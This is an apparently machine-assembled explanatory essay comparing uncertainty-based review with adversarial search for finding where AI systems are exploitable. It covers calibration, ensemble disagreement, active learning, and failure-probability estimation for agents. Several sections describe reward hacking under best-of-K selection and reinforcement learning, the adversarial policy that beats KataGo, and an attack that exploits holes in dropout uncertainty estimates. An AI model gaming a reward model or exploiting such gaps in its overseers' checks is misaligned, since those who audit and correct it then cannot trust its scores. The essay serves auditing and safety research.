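# Whether uncertainty estimates find where AI systems are most exploitable

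## What uncertainty estimates measure and what makes a system exploitable

AI systems such as coding agents and hospital image classifiers produce far more output than people can check, so an auditor, which can be a person or a program, has to choose which cases to inspect. One common rule is to inspect the cases with the highest uncertainty estimates, numbers meant to measure how likely a model's output is to be wrong. The main alternative is adversarial search, which means choosing or generating inputs to make the system fail. Which rule is better depends on what the auditor is trying to find.

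### Confidence and calibration

A model that sorts images into classes gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The simplest uncertainty estimate is one minus the confidence. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, show how such an estimate can be used to decide whether to accept an answer or send it back for review. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a review carries a smaller penalty, γ. The policy with the lowest expected penalty accepts the answer when one minus the confidence is at most γ, and otherwise sends it back. If the penalty for a review is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, every answer below 95% confidence goes to a person.

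A program can estimate a language model's uncertainty by reading the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text in its answer, asking the model to state a percentage, or drawing the answer several times and counting how often the samples agree. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) describes problems with all three methods when the model is a commercial agent that issues database queries or refunds. The vendors' interfaces hide the probabilities. Stated percentages are least reliable on the agent's confident mistakes. Resampling provided little information about two of the paper's agents, because they produced the identical call in 94 to 96% of repeats.

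None of these numbers is worth much unless it tracks being right. Calibration is the property that, among answers given with confidence p, a share p is right:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that reads eye scans. If the classifier is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it gives an 80% chance of disease do show disease.

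Neural networks are not automatically well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer mistakes. It also reported that this could often be fixed with temperature scaling, a simple method that rescales a network's raw scores by a single constant fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found better results for some newer families of models, whose calibration worsened only slowly as the inputs drifted away from the training data. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 language models that state their confidence in words, using 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome.

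Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is still wrong 40% of the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable factual errors if its confidence never changes what it outputs.

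Calibration also does not guarantee a useful ranking of answers, which is mostly what an auditor with a fixed budget needs. The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model above that always reports 60% scores 0.5, whether or not it is calibrated.

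### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how an ensemble measures disagreement

A model's uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce, and aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the task itself, which more data would not reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili would give each answer 50%, the same as for the coin, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, give the example of an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. A photograph of a cow that is too blurry to recognize should raise the classifier's aleatoric uncertainty, and a photograph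 of a screwdriver should raise its epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is hard to separate from aleatoric uncertainty in practice. This matters to an auditor because the epistemic kind looks like the more valuable signal, since it ought to mark inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed its beliefs to two possibilities: either an event is certain to happen or it is certain not to. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means how much the plausible models disagree, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models remain. Both definitions have serious defenders. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, computed by a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A number labelled "epistemic" may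 therefore carry almost the same information as one labelled "aleatoric".

Disagreement is the definition that matters most for what follows, because it is easy to compute. An ensemble is a group of models built for the same task, which differ in their random starting points, their training data or their design. Give all of them the same input, and the spread of their outputs is the ensemble disagreement. For J members with scores $r_1, \dots, r_J$ and mean score $R$, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, define it as the variance:

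$$D = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} (r_j - R)^2.$$

Say five models score an essay 7, 7, 8, 2 and 6. The mean is 6, the squared gaps from it are 1, 1, 4, 16 and 0, and the disagreement is 22/5, or 4.4. If all five had given the essay an 8, the disagreement would be zero. (The scores have to be on a common scale first, or one habitually generous member would look like a dissenter on every essay.)

Rudner and Toner explain that this spread can be read as uncertainty because the members tend to agree on inputs similar to their training data and may diverge on unfamiliar ones. This pattern is not guaranteed. If the essay with five 8s deserves a 3, the ensemble has made a shared error, meaning that all members are wrong in the same direction, and the disagreement is still zero.

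### Reward models and best-of-K selection

Much of the evidence on ensembles concerns reward models. Chatbot developers cannot have a person grade every answer during training, so they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model to predict those judgements. This reward model can score any answer, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot further or to choose among its answers. In best-of-K selection, a program draws K answers to the same prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

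An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and drawing more answers creates more chances of both. Suppose the reward model's errors are independent from one answer to the next and follow a bell curve. The most overrated answer then scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations too high among 10 answers, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for a broader class of errors, the expected gap between the selected answer's score and its true quality grows no faster than the square root of log K, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt. So the overrating grows slowly, but it doesn't stop growing at any value of K. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimisation raises the score through the scorer's mistakes without a matching gain in quality, whether or not anyone intends it.

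### Where errors lie, and where someone can cause them

An exploitable region is a set of inputs on which a system fails and which an attacker or an optimiser can reach deliberately. For a reward model, the inputs are the answers it scores, and the optimiser is best-of-K selection. Game theory has a related but stricter concept. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a player's exploitability as how much more the best possible opponent gains against that player than against perfect play.

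The clearest example comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. This was a confident error, meaning a wrong output given with high confidence (the older name is "unknown unknown"). The error was also repeatable, because one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

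The failure covers a region of many positions. KataGo's developer added positions of this type to its training, and the hardened program stopped losing to the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained that opponent further. Its win rate rose from 0% back up to 92%, using only a slight variant of its old strategy.

An auditor might ask where most errors occur under ordinary use, or where someone who chooses the inputs can cause a failure at will. Safety engineers have long distinguished between similar questions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats estimating the probability of failure and finding any failure as separate tasks, with different algorithms for each.

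A network can get almost every ordinary input right even when a typical input lies close to one it gets wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. They measured the share of ordinary points that the network gets wrong and the average distance from an ordinary point to the nearest error. The trained network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search that moved points along the sphere towards worse results did find mistakes. The nearest mistake was only 0.18 away from a typical point on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

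The cause is geometric. Gilmer and colleagues prove that on this problem, any model that misclassifies a small fixed fraction of the inner sphere has errors within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a typical point, where n is the number of dimensions, however the errors are arranged. The theorem covers only spheres, and real data may behave differently. But it shows that a model with a tiny error rate, even one measured on millions of cases, can still have errors within an attacker's reach.

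### The system's uncertainty and the auditor's

A system's uncertainty is also separate from an auditor's. KataGo's 99% was its own estimate about its game, while an auditor is uncertain about whether the system fails on a given input. Before anyone had tried the ring trick, auditors had good reason to be unsure how KataGo would handle it. After a hundred losses to the trick, they were sure KataGo would fail, but its own estimate was as high as before.

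*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains why the system's uncertainty estimate cannot replace the auditor's. A model's uncertainty is its expected loss if its own beliefs are correct. Checking whether they are correct requires measuring the model's performance against an outside reference, such as a human expert or a physical sensor.

An auditor's uncertainty can also be a computed number. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The researchers ran the detector in simulation at various approach angles and distances, recorded whether it missed the runway, and fitted a separate statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results. For each untested combination of angle and distance,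 the surrogate predicts the chance of failure and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. This uncertainty is large where there have been few tests nearby, and its calculation does not use the runway detector's own confidence.

Zhao and colleagues do something comparable for language-model agents, using a second language model that reads the agent's proposed action and computes a probability that it is correct. On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, the second model's estimate reached an AUROC of 0.825, while the agent's own stated confidence reached 0.598, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. An auditor who reviews the uncertain cases will see quite different ones depending on which estimate is used to select them.

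### A worked example

Suppose a calibrated model produces 10,000 outputs, at just two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Outputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,000 | 90 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 390 |

The auditor can review 1,000 outputs. A random 1,000 would turn up about 39 errors, while the 1,000 uncertain outputs turn up 300, which is nearly eight times as many and 77% of all the errors. This is an excellent result for finding where most errors lie under ordinary use, but it depends on the confidence levels being informative as well as calibrated. If the model had reported 96.1% for every output, it would still have been calibrated, but the auditor would have had to choose outputs at random and would have found only about 39 errors.

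The review finds none of the 90 confident errors. They are no sign of a defect in the confidence levels, because a calibrated model that gives 9,000 answers at 99% must get about 90 of them wrong. Better calibration would not expose them. (The AUROC in this example is about 0.85, which most people would consider good.)

An attacker needs only one of the 90 confident failures, provided it can be repeated. Suppose one comes from an odd phrasing that always makes the model fail and that ordinary users type once in 10,000 requests. If the auditor used all 1,000 reviews on a random sample of the confident outputs, the chance of finding that failure would be one in nine. An attacker who knows the phrasing can send it 10,000 times and get 10,000 failures, each at 99% confidence. The model is calibrated on the ordinary mix of requests, but the attacker sends a different mix.

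All 90 may also be useless to an attacker. If the model draws its answers partly at random, some of the errors may be due to chance, and the model would answer the same request correctly the next time. The table doesn't show whether the errors are repeatable. Testing that requires submitting the inputs again, along with variations on them.

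## The case for checking where a model is uncertain

In the worked example above, the 1,000 least confident outputs contained 77% of the errors. People who favour checking where a model is uncertain expect a broadly similar pattern in real systems, because a model learns from a finite set of examples. The data determine the answer for inputs close to those examples, but many answers fit the data equally well for inputs far from them, so the model's answer there is more or less a guess and often wrong.

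An auditor usually can't see where the training data were thin, but can use ensemble disagreement to infer it. Models that match on the training examples may still differ on new inputs, as Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Suppose ten models learn apartment prices from sales of apartments between 40 and 120 square metres. They will probably give nearly the same price for 80 square metres and ten quite different prices for 600. The spread shows where training data were lacking, and the auditor can compute it without seeing those data or knowing the right price.

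The argument also applies to deliberate exploitation. An optimiser that searches for very high scores, such as best-of-K selection with a large K, tends to find unusual answers. If these are also the answers on which reward models disagree, disagreement should rise as the optimiser enters an exploitable region, and an auditor who monitors disagreement would get a warning.

### Uncertainty sampling and query by committee

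The two standard procedures come from active learning, the study of how a program can choose which examples a person should label. An auditor must make the same choice because every answer from a person costs money.

Uncertainty sampling needs only one model. The program trains the model on the labels it has, runs it on a pool of unlabelled inputs, and picks the input whose prediction has the lowest confidence. A person labels that input, and the program adds the label to the training data and repeats the process. Gleave and Irving note that this rule does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If some inputs have essentially random labels, the program will keep picking them, although their labels teach the model almost nothing.

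Query by committee uses disagreement instead. *Structural query-by-committee* (2018) lays out the original algorithm, which is for yes-or-no questions with error-free labels. The program keeps track of the version space, meaning all the classifiers that agree with every label so far. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw an unlabelled input at random.
2. Draw two classifiers at random from the version space.
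3. If they give different answers, ask a person for the label. If they agree, go back to step 1.
4. Remove every classifier that got the new label wrong.

Suppose a sensor reading lies between 0 and 1, and the right label is "unsafe" above some threshold and "safe" below it. The threshold and the readings are both uniformly distributed over that range. The version space is the gap between the highest reading labelled safe and the lowest labelled unsafe. Two thresholds from this gap disagree only about the readings between them, so the program never requests a label for a reading outside the gap, and it requests labels most often near the middle. Each label shrinks the gap to 60% of its length on average, so the expected gap is below 0.001 after 14 labels. Labelling readings at random would take about 2,000 labels to reach the same expected gap.

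This saving is exponential, and it extends beyond the toy problem. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) credits Freund and colleagues with a 1997 proof that query by committee achieves it under certain assumptions, because the algorithm tends to pick inputs that split the version space into two parts of similar size, and the label then eliminates one of them. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) gives the best-known case, in which a flat boundary through the origin separates the classes and the inputs are uniformly distributed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies this kind of theory to human comparisons of chatbot answers. Its guarantee on the number of labels depends on how hard the particular problem is, while earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

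The assumptions are demanding, though. In the original setting labels contain no mistakes, and one of the candidate classifiers has to be right everywhere. Nobody can enumerate the version space of a neural network either, so in practice the committee is a handful of trained models. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes high disagreement in such a committee as a sign that the training data underrepresent a region or leave it ambiguous. Only the underrepresented regions are worth a label, so researchers often use a measure that tries to leave ambiguity out. If J models give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_J$ for "yes", with mean $\bar p$, the measure is

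$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} H(p_j), \qquad H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The entropy H is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, so I is high only when individual models are fairly sure but contradict each other. If all the models give 50%, as they would for a fair coin toss, the two terms cancel and I is zero. If half the models give 100% and the other half give 0%, I is at its maximum.

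### A theorem about ideal networks

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved a much stronger claim. They showed that an attacker can't find any input that causes a certain kind of ideal model to make a confident mistake, which is what "adversarial example" usually refers to. The model is a Bayesian neural network. It averages the predictions of all possible parameter settings, weighted by how plausible each is given the training data, instead of using just one setting.

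Their definition of an adversarial example covers two cases. One is an input far from the training data that the model still classifies with high probability, such as a picture of static that it labels a "4". The other is an input that the model classifies confidently, plus a small change after which it confidently gives a different class. The theorem then needs two conditions:

- **Invariance.** The network gives the right answer with probability 1 on every training example, and also on every transformed version of it that should keep the same label, such as a digit moved slightly to the left.
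- **Rising uncertainty.** The network's epistemic uncertainty, measured by I, exceeds a fixed level everywhere except close to those examples.

In the proof, an answer is confident if its probability is above 90%. On a training example, the network's probability for "yes" is exactly 0 or 1. Its output changes continuously with the input, so the answer stays confident and doesn't change within a small ball around each example. Outside all the balls, the uncertainty condition requires I to be greater than H(0.1). Since I cannot exceed the total entropy $H(\bar p)$, $H(\bar p)$ is also greater than H(0.1), and the probability lies between 10% and 90%. Every input therefore gets either the same answer as a nearby training example or an answer that isn't confident.

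If the conditions held for a real system, an auditor could guard against this kind of attack just by sending every low-confidence output to a person. The theorem still wouldn't cover every confident error. The network's output determines the size of the balls, so the proof doesn't rule out a ball in which the right answer changes while the network's answer stays the same.

The invariance condition is meant to keep the model useful. A model that is sure only about exact copies of its training examples has no adversarial examples, but it would send nearly everything to review. Gal and Smith illustrate this with the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where an ordinary network made errors close to typical points. A Bayesian network with no built-in symmetry would be unsure about almost all of both spheres. If its design guarantees the same answer under every rotation, it needs only one training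 point per sphere to classify every point on both correctly. Gal and Smith acknowledge that nobody knows the full list of transformations that preserve the right label for photographs.

The uncertainty condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge this, writing that their proof "is not an 'existence' proof". They show what would follow if a network's uncertainty rose fast enough away from the data, and leave it to experiments to determine whether any network meets that condition.

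### How close real networks come

Gal and Smith first tested a near-ideal case. They generated artificial images of three handwritten digits with a model that let them calculate how probable each image was. They then trained a Bayesian neural network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples many parameter settings and is considered the gold standard for such networks. The network's uncertainty was high where images were improbable, as the theory requires.

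They also attacked the network with the method that won a 2017 adversarial attack competition. Under the larger of two limits on how much it could alter an image, the attack changed 97% of an ordinary network's labels and 32% of the Bayesian network's. Random noise of the same size changed 3% and 23% respectively, so the attack was only somewhat more effective than noise against the Bayesian network. The ordinary network was almost fully confident in its wrong answers, while the Bayesian network became more uncertain.

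Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large networks, so practitioners use approximations. A popular one is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Running the same input through many times, with different parts off each time, imitates a committee and takes little compute. Gal and Smith found that dropout's uncertainty estimate has holes, which are regions far from any training data where all the passes agree and the estimate drops to about zero.

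They used these holes to build an attack. They laid a grid over a two-dimensional map of digit images and measured the dropout network's uncertainty at each grid point. Among the points with low uncertainty, they kept those farthest from the training data. The images generated from these points look like nothing in particular, but the network gave 76% of them a class with more than 90% probability, compared with 60% for a standard attack that uses the network's internal gradients. The sample was only 15 images. The attack should worry an auditor because it needs only the uncertainty estimate, so anyone who can query the estimate can search for places where it fails.

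Combining four dropout networks instead of using one cut the success rate of the competition-winning attack from 37% to 26% for small changes to the image, and from 91% to 79% for larger ones. An ensemble of five also made uncertainty better at distinguishing attacked photographs of cats and dogs from clean ones, raising the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.77. Even so, a reviewer relying on uncertainty would still miss many attacked images or check many clean ones.

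### Choosing which comparisons people judge

Most of the practical evidence for using uncertainty estimates comes from training. Researchers let a program choose which pairs of outputs a person compares, then measure how many comparisons a model needs to reach a given quality. This is indirect evidence for an auditor, because it suggests that uncertain cases are informative on average but doesn't measure how many failures a reviewer would find. The best-known positive results are also outdated, since they date from 2017 to 2024 and involve models far weaker than current ones.

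In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari game players from human judgements alone. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. Three reward predictors each learned from a different random resample of these choices. To pick the next comparisons, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most. With 700 human comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

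When the researchers chose pairs at random instead, performance got worse on some tasks and better on others. Gleave and Irving read the results as showing that the ensemble method improved efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues themselves call disagreement a crude approximation to the expected value of the information in each answer, which they would prefer to use.

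A different part of their method did more to prevent exploitation. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the players learned to exploit gaps in the reward predictor. In Pong, for example, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this, because people then judged the behaviour that training had produced. Selecting comparisons at random from current behaviour has the same advantage, so this result isn't evidence for selecting comparisons by disagreement.

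Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, got the largest gain with language models. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. An ensemble of ten small networks estimated the uncertainty. The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws one ensemble member at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then does the same with another member. This rule needed about a tenth of the comparisons to reach the quality that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000. A larger reward model replaced the human judges, so the result shows what is possible with simulated preferences.

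The same experiment included a rule called infomax, which picks the pair of answers whose ranking the ensemble disagrees about most. It did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax wastes comparisons on answers already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only answers that could be the best according to at least one member of the ensemble. This distinction matters for exploitation because best-of-K selection will never choose an answer that every reward model scores low, however much their scores differ.

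*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) explains why the plain approach often disappoints. Labelling happens in large batches, but the measure I scores each comparison separately. Near-copies of a highly uncertain comparison are also highly uncertain, so the program picks them all. The data contained about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts but only about 14,000 distinct posts. In the batches chosen by I alone, only about 70% of the posts were distinct. The paper also attributes the disappointing results to the poor quality of uncertainty estimates for large language models.

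Their remedy adds a second term to the score, which rewards posts unlike those already chosen:

$$\text{score} = I + \beta \times (\text{diversity of the chosen posts}).$$

Here β sets the weight of diversity. Compared with random selection, the combined rule needed 33% fewer labels to reach the same quality on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. The reduction on Reddit posts stayed at 31 to 33% when the underlying language model grew from 7 billion to 140 billion parameters. Uncertainty alone did no better than random selection on Reddit posts, as Gleave and Irving had found, but it did help on news articles. It makes sense that uncertainty would be more useful on unfamiliar material if it detects where training data are thin.

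### What the 2026 experiments add

Two studies from 2026 make the case for using uncertainty look weaker, at least for fine-tuning chatbots. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared rules for choosing which two answers a large language model should rate. They then trained a chatbot and a reward model on each dataset. The table gives the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model. They treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

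| Rule for choosing two answers | Uses uncertainty | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (infomax) | Yes | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Yes | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as rated by the judge | No | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| One likely best and one likely worst answer | Yes | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | Yes | +0.120 | +0.339 |

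Picking the most uncertain pair was worse than picking at random for the chatbot and about the same for the reward model. Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, was worse than random for both. Melikidze and colleagues explain that it tends to pair two strong answers, so the chatbot learns little. The two rules at the bottom are their own, and with them 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better chatbots than 60,000 random ones.

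That is a large saving, but most of it seems to come from the gap in quality between the two answers. The rule that picks the best and worst of all 30 answers does nearly as well without an uncertainty estimate. However, it requires the judge to rate all 30 answers per prompt, while the new rules need ratings for only two. The reward model's predictions, with their uncertainty, therefore replace 28 ratings per prompt, which is useful but different from finding where a model is wrong.

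*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that active selection has little or no benefit over random selection when a chatbot trains on comparisons of its own fresh answers. The paper attributes this to modern models learning a great deal in their initial training and producing varied candidates, so a random choice is usually informative enough. Its experiments covered only one active strategy, which picked uncertain prompts and then filtered the pairs by the difference in their scores. Uncertainty-guided selection may still help in other settings, but it is no longer safe to assume that it beats random selection.

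### Lowering the score where reward models disagree

An ensemble can also protect against exploitation without any human review. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_J$ of several reward models. With R for the mean and D for the disagreement as defined earlier, they are:

$$\text{mean} = R, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_j r_j, \qquad \text{penalised mean} = R - \lambda D,$$

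where λ sets the size of the penalty. Take the earlier essay with scores of 7, 7, 8, 2 and 6. Its mean is 6, its worst case is 2, and with λ = 0.5 its penalised mean is 6 − 2.2 = 3.8. A second essay that gets 5 from all five models scores 5 by every method. The mean therefore picks the disputed essay, and the other two methods pick the undisputed one. A single model that wildly overrates an answer can pull up the mean, but the worst case is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it.

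To measure the effect, the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled the training data for much smaller reward models, trained in groups of five that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often people disagree. They then optimised against the small models and measured the true quality with the large one.

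With best-of-K selection and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the worst case and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, so true quality never began to fall as K grew. The plain mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. All three methods beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the chatbot.

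Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. The two cautious methods reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and quality fell. These results were strong for 2023, though they come from small models and a simulated judge. Eisenstein and colleagues soon reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

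*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a language model as the reviewer instead of a person. During training, a reward model that takes little compute handles the comparisons where its uncertainty is low, and the rest go to a stronger language model that takes more compute. The stronger model's judgments feed directly into the next training update. This automates the auditor's rule of checking where uncertainty is high, and it depends on the reward model being uncertain when it is wrong.

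This is true more often for some reward models than others. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian method. Its measure rewards confident judgements that are right and penalises confident ones that are wrong, counting a judgement as confident when the plausible ranges for the two answers' scores don't overlap. No method was consistently best. The size of the underlying language model, and whether it had already been trained to judge answers, mattered more than the method. Gains on this measure shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence.

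## The case for searching for failures directly

Checking where a model is uncertain helps find failures only if the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. People who favour adversarial search don't want to depend on that. They argue that a system is exploitable if someone can make it fail, whatever the system's reported confidence, so an auditor should try to cause failures directly. An auditor who finds a failure can prove it by running the system on the same input.

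### Why random testing misses rare failures

An auditor who distrusts the model's confidence could also run the system on random inputs and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a system has a small probability p of failing on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in 1/p runs is about 37%, and it takes about 3/p runs to bring that chance down to 5%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and decides that one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not release a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a car meets that standard, it would have to drive the car about 300 million miles without an accident.

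Uesato and colleagues studied programs that control a simulated car driving around a track or a simulated humanoid trying to stay standing. A failure meant the car hit a wall or the humanoid fell. The median humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 episodes, so an auditor would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. That is more episodes than the controller's entire training used.

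### Learning where to look from weaker versions

Their solution was a failure predictor, a second network that takes the starting conditions of an episode (the shape of the track or the initial pose) and outputs the probability that the agent will fail. Because the trained agent rarely fails, the researchers trained the predictor on records from the agent's training, when earlier versions failed much more often. The predictor learned to predict whether each recorded episode ended in failure, given the starting conditions, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent's actions contained.

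A predictor trained this way may badly misjudge how often the final agent fails, but this does little harm because the search uses only the predictor's ranking of the starts. If the true probability of failure is the product of how dangerous the start is and how weak the agent is, an error in the second factor multiplies every estimate for the final agent by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

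The search draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and runs the agent only on the one the predictor rates most dangerous. It repeats this with a fresh batch until the agent fails. This is best-of-K selection with the failure predictor as the scorer, so it also favours inputs that the scorer overrates, but here each overrated input wastes only one episode.

Across five driving agents, random testing needed a median of 198 times as many episodes as the search to find a failure, typically about 1,000 instead of 5. For the humanoid, the median was 3,100 times as many, with 110,000 episodes instead of 33. The search took 6 minutes of computing time to find a fall, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours. Selecting from ten times as many candidates reduced the search's median to 3 episodes in driving and 11 for the humanoid.

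Uesato and colleagues' method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures, and they acknowledge that it is insufficient otherwise. They also tried rerunning every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. For one of the humanoid agents this found no failures, although the agent could fall from other poses. The assumption still held well in both simulations. It is riskier for a system that gains new abilities during training, because its earlier versions can't fail at tasks they can't yet attempt.

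### From one failure to a failure rate

Finding a failure shows that the failure rate isn't zero, but an auditor may also need to know what it is. The share of failures among the tested inputs is no guide, because the search picked those inputs for being dangerous. Importance weighting corrects for this. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate over n runs is

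$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if run t fails and 0 otherwise. A failure on an input that the test picks 50 times too often therefore counts for a fiftieth. If f(x) is the true chance of failure on input x, the average value of each term is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = p.$$

Q cancels out, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictor behind Q is wrong, as long as Q gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the system can fail. A good predictor makes the estimate less noisy. Uesato and colleagues prove that the noise is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) times the square root of f(x). Their program approximates this by drawing random starts and accepting each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure.

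An estimate can be right on average but too low most of the time. Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the agent crashes on 2% of those tracks and 0.01% of the others. The true failure rate is 2.99 in 10,000. The auditor runs 10,000 tests, half of them on hairpin tracks. To correct for testing hairpins so often, each hairpin crash gets a weight of 0.02 and each other crash a weight of 1.98. The 5,000 hairpin tests yield about 100 crashes, which contribute 2 in 10,000 to the estimate. The other 5,000 tests yield no crashes 61% of the time, which makes the estimate about a third too low. In the remaining cases the estimate is too high, so it is still right on average.

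Uesato and colleagues warn that if the predictor underrates some dangerous starts, the estimate is very noisy and, with few samples, often too low. One safeguard is to run random testing in parallel and use the estimate from that testing if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. The problem was manageable in their simulations. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, the weighted method needed 750 episodes in driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail.

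The estimates also help in choosing which version of an agent to release. Among 50 versions of a humanoid controller from different points in training, 36 never failed under random testing, so an auditor using that method would have had to choose among them blindly. The weighted estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable. The choice mattered because reliability did not improve steadily over training, and the last version was not the safest.

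### How a search beat KataGo

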